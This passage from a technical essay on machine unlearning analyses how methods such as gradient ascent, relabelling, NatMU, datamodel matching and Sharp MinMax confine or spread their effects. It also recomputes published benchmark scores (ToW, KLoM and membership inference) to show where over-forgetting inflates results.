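The target for the photograph from above is a wrong answer, so imitating the retrained model can mean replacing a right answer with a wrong one. But training would stop at that target, which is only mildly wrong, whereas plain gradient ascent would keep lowering the margins for both photographs without limit. The model should hardly change on the ordinary photograph.

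A photograph's memorisation score corresponds to how much training on it changes the model's output for that same photograph. Using only these effects to set the targets worked as well as the full formula for random forget sets, but worse when the forget images were related. Memorisation scores alone are therefore not enough to set the targets for most realistic deletion requests, such as a request to remove one person's photographs.

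On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, datamodel matching came close to the quality of retraining and beat every gradient-based method tested. Several of those methods were worse overall than leaving the model untouched. Datamodel matching was least accurate on the retain set, where its outputs on a minority of images still differed noticeably from those of retrained models.

The main drawback is that fitting datamodels requires training many models first. Georgiev and colleagues tried using between 1,000 and 40,000. They leave this training out of their compute comparison because one set of datamodels can serve many deletion requests. That is reasonable for a small classifier, but training so many models is infeasible when the owner can barely afford to train one. A faster estimator called TRAK needs about a thousandth of the compute and still works, though less well. The best practical argument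 for ascent is still that it needs no such preparation.

### Wrong labels as something new to learn

Relabelling avoids the unlimited growth in loss that gradient ascent allows, but it still teaches the model something false. He, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* that relabelling replaces old knowledge with incorrect knowledge when it should only remove the old. If the owner relabels the heron photograph as "teapot", nothing in the retain set supports the new label, so the model can fit it only by memorising that particular file, perhaps more firmly than before. Overfitting to the forget set would then be a new form of the memorisation the owner wanted to remove.

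They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a random 1% of the images as the forget set. Under the earlier methods, forget accuracy fell to the retrained model's level and then kept falling, so a good result depended on stopping at the right moment. Their alternative, NatMU, mixes each forget image with images from the retain set:

1. Find the four classes that the original model considers most likely for the forget image, leaving out its own label.
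2. Choose one retain image from each of these classes.
3. Blend each retain image with the forget image, using a mask that fades gradually across the picture.
4. Label each blend with the retain image's class, and train on the blends together with the retain set.

If one of the blends combines the heron with a stork, the model can predict "stork" from the visible part of the stork, so it learns to ignore the heron's details instead of associating them with a false label. NatMU's forget accuracy settled near the retrained model's instead of continuing to fall. When the forget set was a sub-class of vehicles, the gap to the retrained model was 1.7 points, compared with 39.4 for earlier methods. When settings tuned for removing 10% of the data were reused to remove 1%, the average gap across three datasets was 2.0 points for NatMU and more than 20 for the other methods.

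These results are good evidence that over-forgetting is avoidable, but they don't show that NatMU removes a heavily memorised image, since most images in a random subset have little memorised detail. The complaint about false information applies best to fixed wrong labels. Tang and Khanna's version of relabelling keeps changing the labels, so the model learns to make uncertain predictions instead, and that same pattern revealed the forget images in Golatkar and colleagues' experiment.

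### When a high error is the right target

Maximal error on the forget set is a sensible goal when the model's owner wants to remove a bias, as Kurmanji and colleagues argue. The remaining data may contain the same bias, so matching a model retrained without the forget set could preserve some of it.

For mislabelled data, the goals of raising error on the forget set and imitating a retrained model largely agree. If a cat was labelled as a dog, a model retrained without that image will usually call it a cat, so its error against the wrong label is already high. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes and then unlearned all 100. On test images, the score for confusing the two classes was 92.0 for the original ResNet model, 69.0 after NegGrad, 19.7 after SCRUB and 18.3 after retraining. SCRUB therefore came close to the retrained model even though it is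 designed to produce a high forget error. The same reasoning should apply to poisoned samples that teach a model a wrong answer, since a model trained without them would not have learned it.

Tang and Khanna recommend deliberate overfitting for privacy requests, but these are the hardest case for the method because a conspicuous error does the most harm there. Their signed ToW score also rewards over-forgetting, which may suit the removal of a bias but should be avoided when handling a privacy request.

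The retrained model is also an imperfect standard. Kurmanji and colleagues cite a proof that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost identical weights, so no one can prove from a model's weights alone that it has forgotten anything. Retraining with different settings gives a different distribution of models, and it's not obvious which distribution an unlearning method should match. Georgiev and colleagues accept this, and their definition allows any useful reference distribution that does not depend on the forget set, including models trained with another algorithm. But even this looser standard rules out severe over-forgetting, because a model that fails abnormally on exactly the removed examples still depends on which examples they were.

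## When the effect of overfitting stays on the removed samples

Deliberate overfitting is useful only if it can change the model's answers a lot on the forget set and very little elsewhere. How well it can do this depends on what the forget examples have in common with the other data. In a linear model, a short calculation gives the exact relationship.

### A linear model with two inputs

A linear model multiplies each number in an input x by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w · x. If every input has length 1, the dot product of two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

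Suppose a model's owner wants to lower the output on a forget input by 2. The smallest weight change that does this is −2 times the forget input, and it changes the output on a retain input by −2 times the cosine between the two inputs. The retain output changes by −0.1 if the cosine is 0.05, but by −1.2, more than half of the intended effect, if the cosine is 0.6.

The owner can prevent this spillover by making the update perpendicular to the retain input. If the retain input is (1, 0) and the forget input is (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6. Changing the weights by (0, −2.5) lowers the forget output by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 and leaves the retain output unchanged, but the update is longer, 2.5 instead of 2. For a cosine of c, its length is 2/√(1 − c²), or 4.6 at 0.9 and 14.2 at 0.99.

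An update leaves the outputs on the retain inputs unchanged only if it is perpendicular to all of them. Such an update can't change the forget input's output if that input lies in the *span* of the retain inputs, meaning that it equals a sum of multiples of them. Its output is then the same sum of multiples of their outputs. This would almost certainly be the case for a linear classifier on raw CIFAR-100 pixels, because each image has only 3,072 numbers and there are 47,000 retain images.

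Even very low similarity becomes a problem when the forget set is large. Suppose every pair of inputs has a cosine of 0.05 because they all share a weak common component. The smallest update that lowers the output on all n forget inputs by 2 changes the output on each retain input by −2 · 0.05n / (1 + 0.05(n − 1)):

| Number of forget inputs | Change in each retain output |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 |
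| 10 | −0.69 |
| 100 | −1.68 |
| 3,000 | −1.99 |

With 3,000 forget inputs, the spillover is almost as large as the intended effect. The smallest update relies almost entirely on the shared component, because changing it moves all the forget outputs at once. An update that leaves the shared component unchanged has to change each forget input's private part separately, and its length is about 112, compared with 8.9 for the smallest update. A method whose effect stays local when it removes one example may therefore affect inputs outside the forget set when it removes thousands.

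### From inputs to gradients

The same reasoning applies to a neural network as long as the changes to its weights are small. A small change Δ shifts the network's output on x by about Δ · g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. Gradients therefore take the place of inputs. If one step lowers the output on a forget example by 2, the output on a retain example changes by about

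−2 × (cosine of the two gradients) × (length of the retain gradient / length of the forget gradient)

At a cosine of 0.05, a retain example changes by −0.3 instead of −0.1 if its gradient is three times as long as the forget example's.

Images with dissimilar pixels can still have similar gradients. For a very wide two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights, the expected cosine of two gradients has an exact formula:

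[2u(π − θ) + sin θ] / 2π

Here u is the cosine of the two inputs and θ is the angle between them. The gradient cosine is 0.55 for inputs with a cosine of 0.6, 0.18 for inputs with a cosine of 0.05, and 0.16 for perpendicular inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two inputs activate some of the same neurons, and the second layer's gradients overlap. Tang and Khanna's artificial network keeps its second layer fixed, which removes this source of overlap. If only the first layer is trained, the gradient cosine for inputs with a cosine of 0.05 would be about 0.03. Their analysis therefore leaves out one way forgetting can spread. The formula applies only before training changes the gradients.

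Training a language model to forget one fact can also weaken others. When researchers trained a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", they also weakened "Rome" as the capital of Italy about 75% as much. In the linear example, this would correspond to a cosine of 0.75. The effect seemed somewhat stronger for countries nearer to France, with exceptions, and was very weak in languages with other alphabets. The model apparently lost much of its ability to interpret the English word "capital" in this kind of sentence. The two prompts differ by a single word, so the overlap in their gradients is unsurprising, but the owner of a real forget set would rarely know in advance which other facts overlap with it.

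Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared the predictions of unlearned and retrained models on individual examples. After gradient ascent or random relabelling, the two models' predictions differed more on examples closer to the forget set, with or without further training on the retain set. In their explanation, which resembles Zhao and colleagues' account of relabelling, the training targets conflict with what a retrained model would predict around the forget set, and shared features carry the conflict to nearby examples.

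They address this by training a small "teacher" model on only the forget set's neighbours in the retain set and using its predicted probabilities as targets. When they removed part of a class from CIFAR-100, this brought the model substantially closer to a retrained model, particularly near the forget set. Their finding also shows that scores based on average accuracy, such as ToW, can miss errors near the forget set. If 500 of 47,000 retain images are close to the forget set and the model starts misclassifying half of them, retain accuracy falls by only about half a percentage point.

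### Spare capacity

A perpendicular update exists only if the retain set leaves some directions in weight space unconstrained. A model is *overparameterized* if it has enough weights that many different settings fit every training example. For such models, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, define the correct result of unlearning as the simplest model that fits the retain set, for instance the one with the smallest weights. They require simplicity because the original model already fits the retain set perfectly, so fit alone cannot define a correct result.

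They find this model by minimising the size of the new weights while requiring the update to be perpendicular to the gradient of every retain example. They prove that this method is exact for a linear model. Suppose the two inputs from the earlier example both have a target output of 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (1, 0.5), and the smallest weights that fit the retain input alone are (1, 0). The update is therefore (0, −0.5), and the output on the forget input falls from 1 to 0.6.

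The earlier update of (0, −2.5) satisfies the same perpendicularity condition, but it leads to weights of (1, −2) and a forget output of −1. Both updates keep the retain output at 1, so preserving the retain output does not determine how much to change the forget output. The condition also preserves outputs only for the inputs it covers. A new input, (0.96, 0.28), has a cosine of 0.96 with the retain input. Its output was 1.10 in the original model and would be 0.96 after retraining, but the update of (0, −2.5) lowers it to 0.40. A model can therefore keep perfect accuracy on the retain set while it gets worse on new data.

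Block and colleagues' exact result extends to networks with several linear layers if the owner freezes every layer except the first. For a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation, they prove only that a version of the method yields a network that still fits the retain set and needs no more active neurons than there are retain examples. These properties don't guarantee that the network matches a retrained one.

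They also prove that gradient-based methods do nothing useful if the original model fits its data exactly. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so a step of ascent or descent leaves the weights unchanged, apart from any noise the method adds. This proof covers losses that reach their minimum at an exact fit, such as squared error. A classifier's usual loss, −log p, approaches its minimum but never reaches it. At p = 0.999, the gradient for the right label's score is still 0.001, and it grows as ascent proceeds. For classifiers, the result is better read as a reason ascent starts slowly than as proof that it cannot work.

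One of their experiments shows how badly the effects of ascent can spread. They trained a small network to reproduce a sine curve, with some poisoned points at a height of 1.5 in the training data, and then unlearned them. They measured the error as the largest distance between the network's output and the true curve anywhere in the range, and took the median over 20 trials. Their own method, MinNorm-OG, alternates between the perpendicular update and ordinary training on the retain set. To save computation, it enforces perpendicularity for only a sample of the retain examples in each batch.

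| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Training on the retain set only | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| NegGrad | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

NegGrad improved at first and then got worse, and both ascent methods made the output drift from the curve in places unrelated to the poisoned points. Methods that mainly trained on the retain set tended to stay too close to the original solution. Each input in this experiment is a single number, so inputs can differ in far fewer ways than images can. An error of 0.84 is also large for a curve that ranges from −1 to 1, so even the best method was far from fully repairing the model.

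The most direct evidence that capacity helps comes from image classifiers. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) varied the width of three kinds of network from a hundredth of the standard width to the full width. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 could fit all its training data once it had about a fifth of its standard width. They unlearned 200 images with SCRUB, NegGrad and a method that trains only on the retain set while shrinking the weights. They tuned each method separately for each width, because settings chosen for a wide network could have made the narrow ones look worse than they were.

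To see where the predictions changed, they took 300 flat slices through the space of possible images. Each slice passed through three training images, one of them from the forget set, and they checked the model's answer at 5,625 points on it. They computed two scores:

- the share of points *far* from every forget image where the answer stayed the same
- the share of points *near* a forget image where the answer changed

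When the goal was to make the model misclassify the forget images, SCRUB and NegGrad usually achieved better combinations of the two scores in wide networks than in narrow ones. Wide networks also reached a higher error on the forget set without losing much test accuracy. The method that never used the forget set failed at this goal, particularly in wide networks, because wide networks had memorised the images and the method did nothing to undo this.

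This is good evidence that a large classifier can change its answers in small regions. Its main weakness is that most points on the slices are blends of three photographs, unlike any image in the data, and "near" refers to distance in pixels, by which two photographs of the same heron may be far apart. When the goal was privacy, Alon and Dar compared the scores with those of a retrained model. There, SCRUB and NegGrad did not necessarily change the answers near the forget images, which is reasonable because a retrained model would often give the original answers there too.

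Tang and Khanna also cited spare capacity as a reason for choosing a larger forget part for CIFAR-100 than for ImageNet, but their results don't clearly support the idea. With the highly memorised images, Sharp MinMax with SAM lowered test accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by only 2.6 on ImageNet, where the network has less capacity to spare. The larger forget part may explain the larger drop on CIFAR-100, and part of each drop comes from losing useful images. A fair test would vary only the network's width.

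### Memorised examples and entanglement

Overfitting should affect other examples least when the forget set contains examples that the model had to memorise. A high memorisation score means that training on the other examples does little to help the model label that example. To a first approximation, the amount that training on a retain example helps with a forget example depends on the product of their gradients. The harm that gradient ascent on the forget example does to the retain example depends on the same product. So if training on the retain set helps little with a forget example, ascent on that example should do the retain set little harm.

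Products of opposite sign can cancel, so a low total does not guarantee that every product is small. Mislabelled pictures are a case of this in which the spillover helps. If a photograph of a cat has the label "dog", the true cats in the retain set push the model away from the wrong label, and unlearning that label pushes the model in the right direction on those cats too.

Tang and Khanna's results fit this argument well. They applied Sharp MinMax with SAM, using the same settings, to the CIFAR-100 forget sets with the most and least memorised images. On the most memorised images, it cut forget accuracy by more than 90 points and left retain accuracy 2.6 points below the retrained model's. On the least memorised images, forget accuracy ended about 2 points below the retrained model's, while retain accuracy was 3.8 points below and test accuracy 5.7 points below. So for typical images, training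 meant to overfit to the forget set changed the model more on other images than on the forget set.

The sets also differ in *entanglement*, the overlap between the internal representations of forget and retain images. Zhao and colleagues measured it with a ratio that Tang and Khanna also use:

(spread within the retain set + spread within the forget set) / (squared distances of the two sets' means from the overall mean)

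For example, suppose each image's representation is a single number, and both sets are the same size and have a spread of 1. If their means are 0 and 4, the ratio is (1 + 1)/(4 + 4) = 0.25. If their means are 0 and 1, it is (1 + 1)/(0.25 + 0.25) = 4.

This measure can be misleading because it depends heavily on the means. If retain images cluster at −3 and 3 and forget images at −1 and 1, both means are 0 and the ratio is infinite, although the two sets don't overlap. Tang and Khanna therefore add a measure based on the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far the points of one set must move to match those of the other. Their score is 1 minus this distance, so a higher score means more entanglement. The table gives the score as a percentage, averaged over the three forget sets. In the ASAM columns, both the original training and the unlearning used ASAM with radius 1.0.

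| Model | All classes: SGD | All classes: ASAM | Within classes: SGD | Within classes: ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.0 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 49.3 |
| After NegGrad | 53.5 | 52.4 | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| After Sharp MinMax | 53.9 | 52.7 | 48.4 | 43.6 |

Models trained with ASAM were less entangled both before and after unlearning. But Sharp MinMax hardly differed from NegGrad in entanglement, so its better ToW scores do not seem to come from separating the two sets more cleanly.

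A fall in entanglement after unlearning is also weak evidence that the effect was local. Tang and Khanna's visualizations show forget images moving into the clusters of wrong classes, which would lower the score even if a retrained model would have left them in place. They report no entanglement scores for retrained models, so we can't tell what the right score would be.

Entanglement measured before unlearning is more useful, because an owner can use it to predict spillover. In the original model trained with SGD, the Wasserstein score across all classes was 59.6 for the highly memorised images, 66.3 for the middle group and 63.1 for the weakly memorised ones. It is plausible that the highly memorised images would score lowest, but the differences in score are small compared with those in how the three sets responded to unlearning. The older ratio was 30.5, 95.3 and 32.4, so it could not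 distinguish the easiest set to overfit from the hardest. Tang and Khanna hypothesise that less overlap makes unlearning more effective, but they did not vary overlap while holding memorisation constant. Zhao and colleagues' results with relabelling support the hypothesis more directly.

### Narrow spikes in the learned function

A nonlinear model can avoid spillover in a way that a linear one cannot, by adding a narrow dip to an otherwise smooth function. Statisticians call such functions *spiky-smooth*. If s(x) is the smooth part and D is the distance from x to the forget input, one example is

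f(x) = s(x) − 2 · exp(−D² / 2b²)

The width b controls how far the dip reaches. If the forget and retain inputs have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, they are 0.89 apart. With b = 1, the dip lowers the retain output by 1.34, more than the linear model's 1.2. With b = 0.2, it lowers the retain output by less than 0.0001 and still lowers the forget output by the full 2. A narrow dip works even if the forget input lies in the span of the retain inputs.

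So a function that forgets one input and nothing else exists, but gradient ascent might not find it. A gradient step produces a narrow dip only if gradient similarity falls steeply as inputs move apart, and in the wide two-layer network it falls only from 1 to 0.55 over this distance. A deep network may learn features that separate such inputs more sharply. The local changes Alon and Dar found are consistent with dips around the forget images, but their measurements do not show the shape of the function there.

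Sharpness maximization does not guarantee such a dip either, because it concerns how steeply the loss changes with the *weights*, whereas a dip is a steep change with the *input*. For example, multiplying every input of a linear model by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves the predictions the same and the function as smooth as before, but makes the squared error 100 times as sharp with respect to the weights. Even if the forget part of Sharp MinMax ended up in a sharp region of the loss landscape, this would not show that its effect stayed on the forget images.

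### Restricting the update to chosen weights

Restricting the update to part of the network can reduce or increase spillover. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of its output is (2, 1) for the forget example and (2, 0.1) for the retain example. If both weights can change, the retain output moves 82% as much as the forget output. If only the second weight can change, this falls to 10%. If only the first can change, it rises to 100%.

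Ranking the weights by the size of the forget gradient would select the first weight here, which is the wrong one. Sharp MinMax, as Tang and Khanna describe it in prose, ranks weights this way and does not account for which ones the retain set needs. A ranking that compared the forget and retain gradients would be better for keeping the effect local.

Testing whether a method selects the right weights is difficult because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Grading methods against the weights that one attribution method identifies would only measure agreement with that attribution method. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance which weights will store the facts.

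The researchers further trained two OLMo language models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with text about 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about a group could change only that group's 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set. The unlearning methods then had to remove details such as phone numbers and driver's licence numbers for the first three groups and keep them for the others.

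The leading methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it erased the details thoroughly and could outperform the leading methods.

This strongly supports restricting the update *if* the forget set has weights of its own. The experiment creates that separation by design, much as memorization sinks do, so it can't show how often the separation occurs in a model trained in the usual way. The evidence on that question is discouraging. Boglioni and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2023) and Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that the success of editing or unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights that localisation techniques pick out. They also cite Chang and colleagues (2024), who found that these techniques identify largely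 the same neurons for different memorised passages.

Large gradients seem to be a poor guide to which layers store the information to be removed. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that changing only the last two layers of a language model worked poorly for unlearning, although the gradients there were large. The last layers act directly on the output, so they can have large gradients whether or not they store the information. The paper's method therefore excludes them when selecting which blocks of the network to change.

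*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly distinguishes techniques that look for the components with the most direct effect on the answer from those that look for the layers where the model retrieves the fact. For sports facts, the paper finds these layers by training probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. It hypothesises that they are the better place to edit, because a change near the output could leave the fact available inside the network. All of this evidence comes from language models, and an image classifier may store individual photographs differently. Maini and colleagues found that about five neurons were enough to flip the prediction on a mislabelled image, which gives some reason for optimism about image classifiers.

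### What is proved, measured and conjectured

| Condition for the effect to stay local | Status | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| The forget input lies outside the span of the retain inputs | Proved for linear models | Protects retain outputs exactly, but not outputs on new data |
| The update is perpendicular to the retain gradients and the new weights are as small as possible | Proved to match the simplest fit to the retain set in linear models | Multi-layer linear networks need frozen layers; the guarantee for nonlinear networks is weaker |
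| The forget examples share no component with the retain set, or there are few of them | Proved for linear models | Conjectured for deep networks |
| The network has spare capacity | Measured in image classifiers by Alon and Dar | Not sufficient: ascent still spread widely in Block and colleagues' sine-curve experiment |
| The original model had memorised the forget examples | Measured on CIFAR-100 by Tang and Khanna | The three forget sets also differ in other ways |
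| The forget set and the retain set have low entanglement | Measured for relabelling by Zhao and colleagues | Conjectured for Sharp MinMax |
| Ascent creates a narrow dip around each forget example | Conjectured | Such functions exist, but the evidence that training finds them is indirect |
| The update changes only the weights that store the forget set | Measured in models where Boglioni and colleagues had chosen those weights | Conjectured for ordinary models, where localisation techniques have a poor record |

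## Whether overfitting matches the retrained model or overshoots it

An unlearning step that affects only the forget set can still overshoot, leaving the model less accurate on those examples than the retrained model is. The published ToW scores for Sharp MinMax do not directly show whether this happened, because overshooting raises the score. However, most of the accuracies behind the scores are public, so anyone can recompute them.

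### Why overshooting raises the score

Zhao and colleagues use the absolute value of each accuracy difference in ToW. Tang and Khanna keep the sign, because methods that continue to train on the retain set can become more accurate than the retrained model, and absolute values would penalise them for it.

That is a good reason to keep the sign for retain and test accuracy, but it doesn't apply to forget accuracy. If the goal is to imitate the retrained model, scoring lower than that model on the forget set is an error, even if the unlearned model does well on other data.

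With the signed version, the retrained model no longer gets the best possible score. Tang and Khanna's accuracies and scores for the middle group of CIFAR-100 images imply that the retrained model correctly classifies about 57.5% of the forget images and 74.1% of the test images. Scores calculated from these two figures closely match the ones they report for NegGrad, SalUn and Sharp MinMax. The retrained model scores 100, but a model that matched it on the retain and test sets and got every forget image wrong would score 157.5.

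Overshooting can therefore compensate in the score for damage to the rest of the model. Sharp MinMax with ASAM at radius 0.1 got 42.7% of the middle group right, about 15 points below the retrained model. Its factors are 0.912 for retain, 1.148 for forget and 0.917 for test, which multiply to 0.960, or a score of 96.0. If it had matched the retrained model exactly on the forget set, the forget factor would have been 1 and the score would have been 83.6.

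### The CIFAR-100 scores recomputed

A simple correction is to take the absolute value for the forget set only, which is consistent with Tang and Khanna's reason for keeping the sign elsewhere. The next table shows the corrected results for the middle group, for the original model trained with SGD.

| Method and optimiser | Forget accuracy | Signed ToW | ToW with absolute forget term |
|---|---|---|---|
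| NegGrad, SGD | 60.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| NegGrad, SAM 0.1 | 80.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| Random relabelling, ASAM 1.0 | 38.7 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| SalUn, ASAM 1.0 | 48.2 | 92.2 | 76.5 |
| SCRUB, ASAM 1.0 | 85.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Sharp MinMax, SGD | 66.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Sharp MinMax, ASAM 0.1 | 42.7 | 96.0 | 71.3 |
| Sharp MinMax, ASAM 1.0 | 46.9 | 94.9 | 76.7 |
| Sharp MinMax, SAM 0.1 | 60.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

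After the correction, the two versions of Sharp MinMax with the highest signed scores drop below NegGrad with SGD, because those scores depended on overshooting. The SAM version's score does not change, because its forget accuracy is slightly above the retrained model's, and it now leads the table by almost eight points. The correction undermines the ASAM results but strengthens the case for the SAM version.

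The highest score in the main CIFAR-100 experiments also results from overshooting. When the original model was trained with ASAM at radius 0.1, Sharp MinMax with ASAM at radius 1.0 scored 99.4 on the middle group. That score suggests a nearly perfect match with retraining, even though the model was about 6 points below the retrained one on the retain set, 8 below on the test set and 14 below on the forget set. With the absolute forget term, the score drops by 25 points to 74.4, far more than the variation between random seeds, which was about one point for NegGrad.

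How close the SAM version comes to the 57.5% target depends on the original model. With the same unlearning settings, its accuracy on the middle group was 60.9% for the original model trained with SGD, 55.0% and 64.3% for the two trained with ASAM, and 76.4% for the one trained with SAM. The objective doesn't include the target, so landing near it is partly luck. The retrained model was always trained with SGD, and one trained with SAM might have a different accuracy. After the correction, Sharp MinMax with SAM still beats every version of NegGrad on this group for all four original models.

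The retrained model gets almost all of the weakly memorised images right, so every forget image that a method gets wrong raises its signed score. Correcting this lowers the score of Sharp MinMax with SAM on these images from 92.5 to 88.9, but lowers its average over the three forget sets only from 91.3 to 90.2. The average for Sharp MinMax with ASAM at radius 1.0 falls from 87.9 to 79.9, just below NegGrad with SGD at 80.6.

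### The most memorised images

The correction makes no difference on the highly memorised CIFAR-100 images. The retrained model gets about 3.3% of them right, and none of the methods went below that with any of the original models. Sharp MinMax with SAM reached 7.1%, 3.8 points above the retrained model, while NegGrad with SGD was 9.6 points above it. By this measure, the stronger removal was closer to retraining.

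But accuracy can hardly detect an overshoot when the target is so near zero. Suppose the retrained model gives the correct label of a forget image a probability of 0.05 and the unlearned model gives it 0.000001. Both misclassify the image, so their accuracy is the same, but their losses are 3.0 and 13.8. An outsider who sees the probabilities could easily tell the two models apart. One would expect this kind of overshoot from ascent because it keeps raising the loss after the answer has become wrong.

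### ImageNet and the vision transformer

Sharp MinMax overshoots less on ImageNet. The published scores imply that the retrained model gets about 14% of the highly memorised images and 52% of the middle group right. These are the corresponding forget accuracies for the original model trained with SGD:

| Method and optimiser | Highly memorised | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model (implied) | 14 | 52 |
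| NegGrad, SGD | 25.1 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad, ASAM 1.0 | 28.4 | 62.0 |
| Sharp MinMax, ASAM 0.1 | 10.6 | 50.6 |
| Sharp MinMax, ASAM 1.0 | 15.9 | 54.6 |
| Sharp MinMax, SAM 0.1 | 16.7 | 56.2 |

Sharp MinMax with ASAM at radius 1.0 comes within about two points of the target on both sets without going below it, so its lead over NegGrad doesn't depend on the signed score. The version at radius 0.1 falls slightly below the target, and its score on the highly memorised images drops from 78 to about 73 after the correction. Although the radius 1.0 version comes close to the retrained model on the forget set, its retain accuracy for the middle group was 88.7%, compared with 97.4% for the retrained model.

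The vision transformer results are harder to interpret. Sharp MinMax with ASAM scored above 100 on the weakly memorised images, reaching 105.9 for an original model trained with SAM. Such scores could come from overshooting on the forget set, better retain or test accuracy than the retrained model, or both. Tang and Khanna do not report separate accuracies for this experiment.

### Comparing distributions with KLoM

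Unlearned models can match the average accuracy of retrained models on the forget set without matching their predictions on individual images. Suppose two forget images are each classified correctly by half of all retrained models. If unlearned models always get one right and the other wrong, their average accuracy is also 50%, but they differ from retrained models on both images.

KLoM detects this because it makes a separate comparison for every image:

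1. Take a group of unlearned models and a group of retrained ones.
2. Record the margin by which each model favours the image's right label.
3. Sort the margins into bins, giving one histogram for each group.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two histograms, and average it over the images.

Margins that are too low count against a model just as margins that are too high do, so overshooting can't improve the score. Tang and Khanna computed it for NegGrad on CIFAR-100. These are the results for original models trained with SGD, where lower is better:

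| Forget set | Forget: SGD | Forget: SAM | Retain: SGD | Retain: SAM | Test: SGD | Test: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly memorised | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.072 | 0.041 | 0.129 | 0.108 |
| Middle | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| Weakly memorised | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.127 | 0.109 |

Tang and Khanna emphasise the average of all nine figures, which is 0.097 for SGD and 0.083 for SAM. But six of the nine are for the retain and test sets. SGD also did better on the two harder forget sets when the original models were trained with SAM. For those models, the gap on the middle group was much wider, at 0.151 for SGD and 0.246 for SAM. The retrained models were trained with SGD, which may explain part of that gap.

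These figures do not show what happens when a model overshoots the retrained model's accuracy, because neither version of NegGrad fell below that accuracy on the two harder sets. They also leave out Sharp MinMax, whose ASAM versions did fall below it on the middle group. KLoM would be most informative for those models.

The measurements are also coarse. Tang and Khanna used ten models per group and ten bins, whereas Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared groups of 100. With so few models, chance alone produces a positive score. By a standard approximation, two groups of n models from the same distribution have an expected divergence of about (k − 1)/n on an image whose margins fall into k bins. With ten models per group and two bins, this is 0.1, about as large as many of the figures in the table. The chance contribution should be similar for both optimisers, so comparing them still has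 some value. However, the difference of 0.009 on the highly memorised images is too small to rely on. The difference of 0.037 on the middle group is more convincing.

The scores would be much easier to interpret with two reference points. The score of a second group of retrained models would show how much of the distance is due to chance, and the score of the original model would show how much of the distance NegGrad removed.

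### What the membership inference scores measure

For their membership inference test, Tang and Khanna trained a classifier on the unlearned model's output probabilities to tell retain images, which were in the training data, from test images, which were not. They then applied it to the forget images. This is a *population-level* test because it uses the same rule for every example.

The scores nearly match the model's error rate on the forget set, so the rule seems to be simply that a right answer means the image was in the training data. This works to some extent because the model is right more often on retain images than on test images.

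It is also unclear which scores are good. Tang and Khanna write that they expect forget images to be classified as "non-training" data, which would make a high percentage desirable, but they count a lower score as better. They also describe the ideal as close to 0.5. Counting lower as better favours methods that forget very little. The lowest average in their comparison is 5.7, for SCRUB with ASAM on the original model trained with SAM. That model still got 85.6% of the highly memorised images right, compared with about 3% for the retrained model.

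The sensible target is the retrained model's own score. If the near-identity with the error rate holds for that model too, its scores would be about 97, 42 and 0 on the three forget sets:

| Method and optimiser | Highly memorised | Middle | Weakly memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model (implied) | 97 | 42 | 0 |
| NegGrad, SGD | 86.9 | 37.2 | 2.2 |
| NegGrad, ASAM 1.0 | 84.5 | 30.1 | 0.7 |
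| Random relabelling, SGD | 90.8 | 62.9 | 10.8 |
| SalUn, ASAM 1.0 | 79.1 | 51.8 | 4.5 |
| SCRUB, ASAM 1.0 | 46.5 | 14.9 | 0.1 |

NegGrad with SGD comes closer to this target than NegGrad with ASAM on the two harder sets, the reverse of Tang and Khanna's ranking. Random relabelling is closest on the highly memorised images but overshoots badly on the middle group. Tang and Khanna did not report membership inference scores for Sharp MinMax.

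Another common population-level test, which Kurmanji and colleagues used, tries to tell forget images from test images. It works when the two kinds of image are equally difficult, but not when the forget set consists of outliers. Suppose a rule labels every misclassified image as a forget image and every other image as a test image. With equal numbers of highly memorised and test images from CIFAR-100, this rule would be right about 86% of the time on the retrained model, even though that model was not trained on the forget images. It would be right about 78% of the time on the NegGrad model with SGD, and 82% on Sharp MinMax with SAM. Anyone who read these figures as privacy leaks would conclude that both methods protect the images better than retraining does. The test needs the retrained model as a baseline, or test images that are as unusual as the forget images.

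### Testing one example at a time

A population-level test can also miss large errors that cancel out across the forget set. For example, retrained models might give one forget image a margin of about 3 and another a margin of about −3, while unlearned models give them −3 and 3. Pooled over both images, the margins have the same distribution for both kinds of model, so a single rule for all images cannot tell which kind produced a margin any better than guessing. If each image's margins vary with a standard deviation of 1, a separate rule for each image would be right 99.9% of the time.

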